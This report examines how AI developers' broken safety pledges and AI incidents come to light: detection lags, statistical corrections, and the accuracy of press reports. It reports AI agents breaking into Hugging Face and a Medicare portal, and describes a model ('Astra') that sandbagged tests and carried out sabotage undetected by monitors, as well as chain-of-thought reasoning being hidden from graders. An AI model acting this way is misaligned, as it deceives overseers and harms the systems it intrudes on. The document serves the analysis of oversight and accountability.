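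The gap between the access and the email was 83 days, measured in a single time zone. The well-known figure of 84 days, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, comes from counting from an American date to an Australian one.

### When OpenAI began to break the compute pledge

It is much harder to date the start of the breach for OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power, because the promise had no schedule. OpenAI announced it on 5 July 2023, and Kahn reported the breach 321 days later, on 21 May 2024. The breach almost certainly began after the announcement, so the actual lag was shorter.

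If OpenAI owed the team 20% every year, the shortfall probably began with the first quarterly budget, perhaps in October 2023, about 230 days before Kahn's report. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, the team might have been on schedule until the company disbanded it. News of the disbanding came on 17 May, four days before Kahn's report, though Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) says the change had begun "weeks ago". If other teams' work counts towards the promise, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep it and may not have broken it.

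The end date is also uncertain because it depends on what counts as a credible report. Nex AI News' *OpenAI created a team to control ‘superintelligent’ AI* (18 May 2024) cites someone from the team who said that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute. If a credible report must include an actual figure, the end date is April 2026, when *The New Yorker* published one.

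### Nine cases

The table measures the lag for the compute pledge from its announcement, the only certain start date. For incidents, it measures the lag from the event to the first public report.

| Case | Kind | Began | First credible public report | Channel | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's lifetime exit agreements | Hidden practice, no commitment broken | 2019 or earlier | May 2024 | Insider, through a reporter | Over 1,580 |
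| OpenAI's 20% compute pledge | Probable breach | 5 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | Insiders, through a reporter | 321 |
| Safety frameworks missing after Seoul | Breach | 10 February 2025 | 19 February 2025 | Tracker | 9 |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies | Incident | 14 May 2025 | 14 May 2025 | Users | 0 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Breach | August 2025 | September 2025 | Tracker | At least 28 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Probable breach, disputed | 5 February 2026 | 10 February 2026 | Watchdog reading public documents | 5 |
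| Intrusions by Anthropic's models | Incident | April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | The company | 91 to 120 |
| Access to the Medicare portal | Incident | 18 June 2026 | 23 September 2026 | The company, then the government | 97 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Incident | 11 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Victim | 5 |

These cases can't support averages because there are few of them and they were chosen to illustrate different channels of exposure. Only four are breaches or probable breaches.

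The short lags of the three cases that outsiders found in public documents also depend on how the table dates them. It counts from the day the company releases a model or misses a public deadline, so the evidence is available from the start. For GPT-5.3-Codex, this leaves out any earlier internal use. Other cases, such as Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, can't go in the table because nobody has published a start date.

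### Why recent breaches seem to come out faster

Even a complete list of reported breaches would make detection in recent years look faster than it really is, because it would leave out breaches nobody has found yet. Statisticians call this right truncation. If a breach began in January 2026 and takes two years to surface, it won't be on the list until 2028, while one that surfaced within a week is already there.

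In a hypothetical case, developers commit ten breaches every 1 January, and the speed of detection never changes. Of each ten, two become public after one month, two after six months, two after 18 months and two after 30 months. The other two never do. At the end of 2026, a researcher looks back over the past three years.

| Year the breaches began | Found by the end of 2026 | Average lag of those found |
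|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 of 10 | 14 months |
| 2025 | 6 of 10 | 8 months |
| 2026 | 4 of 10 | 3.5 months |

Detection seems to have become four times as fast, although nothing has changed.

A variant of survival analysis for truncated data partly corrects this by comparing only breaches that have had the same time to come out. In the usual method, medical researchers count patients who are still alive at the end of a study as having survived for at least a certain time. Researchers can't count hidden breaches this way because they don't know the breaches exist.

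Only the 2024 breaches have had 30 months. Eight of them came out, six within 18 months. The breaches of 2024 and 2025 have all had at least 18 months, and 12 of them came out in that time, eight within six months. The share of discoveries that happen within six months is therefore

6/8 × 8/12 = 1/2.

If the researcher had simply counted all 18 known breaches, she would have found that 12, or two-thirds, came out within six months. The corrected figure is accurate for breaches that come out within 30 months, but it can't show that two in every ten never come out.

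A list of all model releases would help a little, since it would include releases with no reported breach. But researchers wouldn't know whether the developers of those releases had kept their promises or hidden a breach.

Four of the nine cases in the table of real events began in 2026, so none of those four can have taken a year to come to light. If a breach began the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and stayed hidden as long as the exit agreements did, the public would not hear about it until at least June 2030.

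### How long fraud lasts

Fraud examiners have far more data on how long misconduct lasts. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. Because the association selects cases by investigation date, a fraud that began ten years ago is as eligible as one that began last year. This avoids much of the truncation problem, though frauds that nobody found are still missing.

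The median fraud lasted 12 months before someone detected it. A third lasted six months or less, and 5% lasted more than five years. The duration varied with how the fraud came to light.

| How the fraud came to light | Median duration |
|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 months |
| Account reconciliation | 8 months |
| Tip, internal audit, management review, document examination or accident | 12 months |
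| Confession | 14 months |
| External audit | 18 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 24 months |

ACFE suggests that organisations that actively look for fraud can find it up to four times faster. That may overstate the benefit, because monitoring might mainly catch simple thefts that would have come out soon anyway, while the police may mostly handle large, long-running schemes. Still, a company that checks its records every week could plausibly find problems sooner than one that waits to be told about them.

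Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Organisations with a formal way to report fraud detected it after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. A well-run internal channel might therefore expose a broken safety promise sooner, unless the managers who receive the report ordered the breach.

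Seniority made a larger difference. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14 months, and those by owners and executives 23 months. Executives usually decide whether to release a model early or refuse a safety team its computing power, so 23 months is probably a better guide to broken AI promises than 12. Even 23 months may be too short, because the employer in these fraud cases was the victim and wanted to know the truth, whereas a developer that skips a promised test benefits from the breach.

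### The Arthur Andersen estimate

To estimate how many frauds nobody finds, researchers need a group of companies that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny than others. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. All of them then needed new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Reporters and short sellers were also searching these companies for another fraud like Enron's. The three economists counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. Managers could not have expected the extra scrutiny when they started these frauds, so it can't have deterred them.

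The estimate depends on two assumptions. One is that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. If both are true, the share of former Andersen clients caught is the real rate of fraud, and

chance of detection in normal times = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught.

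The ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected. Judging by the published figures, this is based on only seven frauds among 353 former Andersen clients (2.0%) and 14 among 2,404 other companies (0.6%). The ratio was 0.34 for corrected accounts, 0.47 for securities fraud lawsuits and 0.52 for SEC enforcement actions.

Dyck and his co-authors' best estimate is that 33% of frauds come to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It pools the auditor-detected frauds with the corrected accounts, where they think the new auditors were most likely to have found everything. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light, so by this estimate the true share would be about 10%.

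The economists have good evidence that Andersen's clients weren't unusually dishonest. Between 1998 and 2000, these companies looked no worse than others on eight measures of misconduct or the risk of it. The economists also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded and the ratios should have been close to 1. The ratios for corrected accounts and SEC actions were, but the ratio for lawsuits was 0.63. That could be chance, since there were only 53 cases, but it casts some doubt on the original 0.47.

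The new auditors and reporters almost certainly missed some frauds at the former Andersen clients, which would make the real chance of detection lower than the estimate. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their estimate an upper bound.

That argument works only if everyone judged the two groups by the same standard. A nervous auditor taking over from Andersen might have demanded corrections to borderline accounts that another auditor would have accepted. Some of the gap would reflect stricter judgment instead of hidden misconduct, and the real chance of detection could be higher than estimated. This matters because the best estimate draws on 168 corrected accounts and only 21 auditor-detected frauds, and the economists don't count every correction as fraud.

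A detection rate of one in three is a reasonable rough estimate for accounting misconduct at large American companies, but there is little basis for applying it to AI promises. Dyck only speculated that the ratio was similar in Canada, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. AI developers also differ from those companies in who watches them and how clear their promises are. There are far too few developers to repeat the study, which compared more than 2,700 companies.

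The Medicare case suggests that closer scrutiny would turn up more incidents at AI developers too. OpenAI found the access only when it searched its past runs for misbehaviour. Another developer might have similar incidents in its logs and not know about them.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture, which needs only two lists. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back, then later catches some more. If a third of the second catch have marks, she probably marked about a third of all the fish in the lake.

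The same reasoning works for breaches. Let n1 be the number that reporters find, n2 the number that trackers find, and m the number that both find. The trackers have found a share m/n1 of the reporters' cases. If they have found the same share of all N breaches, then n2 ≈ N × m/n1, and so

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m.

For example, if reporters find 12 breaches, trackers find 10, and four are on both lists, the estimated total, N, is about 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The lists contain 18 different breaches, so about 12 remain unknown. The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. With five shared breaches, the estimated total would be 24, and with three it would be 40.

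The formula also assumes that the two groups work independently. Suppose the trackers tell the reporters about four breaches that only the trackers had found. The reporters' list grows to 16 and the overlap to eight, so the estimate falls to 16 × 10 / 8 = 20. Together the lists still contain the same 18 breaches, but now only two seem to be missing instead of 12. Shared tips lower the estimate because they increase the overlap without adding new breaches. Breaches at famous companies have a similar effect, since both groups are more likely to notice them.

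Specialisation has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If reporters rely on leaks and trackers compare policy pages, few breaches will be on both lists, even if the two groups together have found most of them.

AI watchdogs and reporters share so much information that the method wouldn't work on their existing lists. For example, the cases of Grok Code Fast 1 and GPT-5.3-Codex would appear on both lists, although watchdogs found both and reporters only spread the news. A researcher could count only the cases that each group found independently, but these are rare because few people look for a breach that is already in the news.

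Two watchdogs could avoid this problem by checking the same 40 system cards separately and comparing their findings only at the end. This would require little beyond the time to read the cards. Their estimate would cover only breaches that a careful reader could detect from a system card.

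## How often public reports of breaches are right

Two watchdogs who misread a rule in the same way will both report a breach that never happened. A count of breaches is only as good as the reports in it, so readers need a way to judge a report once the company has replied and more evidence has come out. Five ratings cover most cases:

- Confirmed: the company admits the central claim, or an authentic document or public record proves it.
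- Partly conceded: the company accepts part of the claim and denies or ignores the rest.
- Disputed over interpretation: both sides accept the main facts but disagree about what the promise required.
- Unresolved: the company hasn't answered the claim, or outsiders can't check its answer.
- Contradicted: later evidence shows that the central claim is false, which makes the report a false alarm.

The ratings describe what outsiders can establish, not how likely a claim is to be true. *Fortune*'s 2024 report on OpenAI's compute pledge is probably right, but it counts as unresolved because OpenAI never responded to it.

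A report can be wrong in three ways, and each needs a different check. One is that it gets the facts wrong, for example because a reporter missed Larkfield's tests at a second firm. Larkfield's records would show whether those tests took place.

A report can also get the facts right but misstate the promise. Suppose Larkfield tested for only nine days, but had already dropped its thirty-day rule. A report that it broke the rule would be wrong, and only a dated copy of the framework would show this. OpenAI's compute pledge is easy to misstate in this way. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had in July 2023, but some coverage made this sound like 20% of a growing total.

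A headline or a later article may overstate an accurate report. For example, "Larkfield tested for nine days" may become "Larkfield skipped safety tests", and readers have to check the original to notice the change.

### Twelve reports

| Claim | Channel | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made departing staff accept lifetime silence to keep their equity | Insider, through a reporter | Confirmed |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to 20% of the promised compute | Anonymous sources | Unresolved |
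| Meta's rules let chatbots have romantic conversations with children | Leaked document | Confirmed |
| OpenAI executives put speed ahead of staff warnings about monitoring | Anonymous sources and emails | Partly conceded |
| Astra used a technique that showed less of its reasoning | Anonymous source | Partly conceded |
| Seoul signatories missed the deadline for safety frameworks | Tracker | Confirmed |
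| xAI released a model that exceeded its own limit on lying | Tracker | Disputed over interpretation |
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards | Watchdog reading public documents | Disputed over interpretation |
| Grok still made sexualised images after X announced curbs | Tests by reporters | Unresolved |
| An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face | Victim | Confirmed |
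| An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal | Government | Confirmed |
| OpenAI let graders see models' reasoning during some training | The company, with outside review | Confirmed |

Six reports are confirmed, two partly conceded, two disputed over interpretation and two unresolved. None is contradicted.

Some of these ratings are debatable. In its reply to the report of ignored warnings, OpenAI admitted "a need to move faster" but not that executives had dismissed the warnings, so a stricter judge would rate that report unresolved.

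OpenAI itself reported the last case in the table. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that AI graders helping to set a model's rewards could see its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader and hides what it is doing. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no sign that the mistake had made the models harder to monitor. Anthropic has made the same mistake. Companies' reports about themselves nearly always count as confirmed, so adding more of them would raise the share of confirmed reports without showing that outsiders are accurate.

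The absence of false alarms among these twelve reports is also weak evidence that false alarms are rare. All twelve became prominent enough to examine, and a false report that nobody followed up would probably be missing from this group. Even in a random sample of twelve, finding no false alarms would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence.

Companies rarely confirm an accusation unless the accuser already has proof, as Reuters did with Meta's rules. A company's silence doesn't show whether the accusation is true. The company may ignore an accurate story in the hope that it fades, or leave a false one unanswered because a rebuttal would reveal secrets.

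Only four of the twelve reports clearly accuse a company of breaking a particular safety commitment: those on the compute pledge, the Seoul frameworks, xAI's limit and GPT-5.3-Codex. Of these, only the report on the Seoul frameworks is confirmed. Counting only cases as clear as the "smoking gun" frauds would therefore leave one broken commitment.

### The Information's story about Astra

The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It reported that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its "thinking". According to the extracts in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, the claim came from one person with knowledge of Astra's development. The article said the limitation "isn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra" but that other developers might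 take the technique further.

The technique is called recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is called a looped transformer. An ordinary language model passes its input through a stack of layers once for each token it writes. A looped model passes it through some of those layers several times for each token, so more of its computation happens where nobody can read it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that in some studies looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

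How much reasoning a looped model can hide depends on its total depth, counting every pass through its layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model.

About four hours after the story appeared, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but gave no figure for either.

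Pachocki didn't say what the reporting had confused. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’* notes that he didn't deny using recurrent depth. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be* says The Information had also reported that limit. Pachocki was therefore mainly answering people who had read more into the article than it contained.

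In the same post, he also called the monitoring of written reasoning "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", for reasons that didn't depend on the architecture.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught by the company's internal monitors. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

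On 6 September Pachocki expanded on his concern in an essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026). According to the extracts in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

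OpenAI and The Information agreed that Astra was harder to monitor but disagreed about why. Tomek Korbak, who was still at OpenAI, attributed this to a jump in the model's intelligence rather than to changes in its architecture. His view deserves some weight because he was campaigning inside the company against designs that hide reasoning, so he had little motive to excuse one.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* gives a reason to doubt that intelligence explains the whole drop. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve, without writing out any reasoning, maths problems that take a person about 30 minutes. The post puts the figure expected from Astra's general ability at five to nine minutes. But the institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate, so the cause of the drop is still unsettled.

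It is also unclear which promise OpenAI would have broken. Before Pachocki replied, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". The nearest thing to a written version of that redline is a July 2025 position paper, which doesn't commit any company to anything. The paper, by around forty researchers including Pachocki, called the monitoring of written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity, according to TNW (2026).

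In the system card, OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a "core goal", and a company can miss a goal without breaking a promise. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI promises in the card not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without saying what the limit is. Outsiders therefore won't be able to tell when OpenAI has passed it.

### How the story grew

Later accounts of the Astra story made stronger claims than the original. Semafor wrote that OpenAI might have "purposely limited the visibility into the model's outputs" to improve its capabilities, presenting a side effect as an aim. TNW used the word "deliberately" but added that the company hadn't confirmed this. RBC-Ukraine said in *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше* that the technique makes analysis by outside observers almost impossible.

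The week after the launch, Mint's opinion column *AI models that don't explain themselves* said Sam Altman had "fired the starting gun on a more dangerous race". That is a judgment about what competitors will do, so it isn't a factual error. Ryan Greenblatt had a similar worry, because a model with few loops might be easy to run with many more. Pachocki's figure for Astra's depth doesn't rule that out.

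Some critics corrected themselves in public. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project first called the news "very bad if true". After Pachocki's post, he wrote that the architecture was "less bad than I assumed" but that companies still shouldn't go further in this direction.

### Corrections and how far they travel

*Fortune* corrected its report on GPT-5.3-Codex on the day of publication. According to the note at the end of Nolan's article, the magazine moved OpenAI's denial higher in the story and changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the watchdog's allegation. It also clarified that OpenAI had meant its statement in the system card to explain ambiguous wording. The article kept the allegation, so the correction mostly changed the emphasis.

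The article's web address still has the old wording. The note comes after the last paragraph, so people who read the first version or saw only its headline on social media are unlikely to find it.

It is easier to trace what happened after METR and Redwood published a correction to OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face. Nine days later, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) still said that a model had broken in "to get the answers to a benchmark test", the old explanation, which was simpler and had been public for a month longer.

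The Astra system card has a dated change log, which makes its corrections easier to notice. In the entry for 22 September, OpenAI says it revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the earlier test incorrectly. The entry doesn't give the old scores, so a reader needs a saved copy of the earlier card to find out how wrong they were.

### Why many sources may be few

A false claim can also spread before publication, among the people a reporter interviews, as it would if Larkfield's contractor were mistaken and had told his colleagues. Statisticians have a formula for how little such sources add. Suppose n sources each estimate something, such as the length of the test. Their estimates are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Averaging their answers is then only as accurate as averaging those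 of a smaller number of independent sources:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With 24 sources and a correlation of r = 0.5, the effective number of sources is 24 / 12.5, or about 1.9. Six sources with the same correlation give 1.7, and the effective number cannot exceed two, however many sources there are. A 25th source of the same kind would add almost nothing, but an independent one, such as the accountant who paid the testing firm, would add one full source.

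Mills cited more than two dozen people in her November story about unreleased models, but this calculation doesn't measure how reliable that story is. Nobody knows r for her sources, though it is probably lower because some of them worked for rival companies. If r were 0.1, 24 sources would count for about seven independent sources.

The formula also applies to news coverage. Ten articles that repeat The Information's claim without new reporting have a correlation of 1 and count as one source.

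### False alarms and missed breaches

A watchdog has to decide how sure it must be before it publishes. Let p be the probability that an accusation is true, B the benefit of exposing a real breach and C the cost of a false alarm. Publishing is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C).

If a false alarm would do a small watchdog group four times as much harm as a true report would do good, the group should publish only when it is more than 80% sure. A large newspaper with its own lawyers might put the harm at only twice the benefit, so it could publish when more than 67% sure. If both were 75% sure based on the same evidence, only the newspaper would publish.

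A small watchdog group has good reason to fear making a false accusation, because readers and journalists might not trust its next report and the company could sue. The Midas Project couldn't get insurance even though nobody had sued it.

But a higher bar for publishing also leaves more real breaches unreported. Suppose a watchdog has 40 suspected breaches, of which 20 are real. With a low bar, it publishes 24 accusations and is right about 18. With a high bar, it publishes nine and is right about eight. Its accuracy rises from 75% to 89%, but the number of real breaches it leaves unreported rises from two to 12. Outsiders see only the published accusations, so they can notice the improved accuracy but not the ten additional missed breaches. Similar caution may partly explain why none of the twelve reports was contradicted.

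False alarms can also harm people other than the accuser. Pachocki feared that competitors who wrongly believed OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning would give it up too. The Information's story did prompt him to reveal something about Astra's depth within hours, before the model was released. But OpenAI's search for the story's source also led to the inquiry in which it fired Korbak and two colleagues, as Hindustan Times reported.

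Watchdogs can reduce the harm from false alarms by claiming only what they can show. "Larkfield's system card doesn't say how long outside testers worked" is accurate whether or not Larkfield kept its promise, and it gives the company a question to answer. Adler limited his claim in much the same way by saying "if", and Kahn kept that word when he quoted him, though a hurried headline writer might have dropped it.
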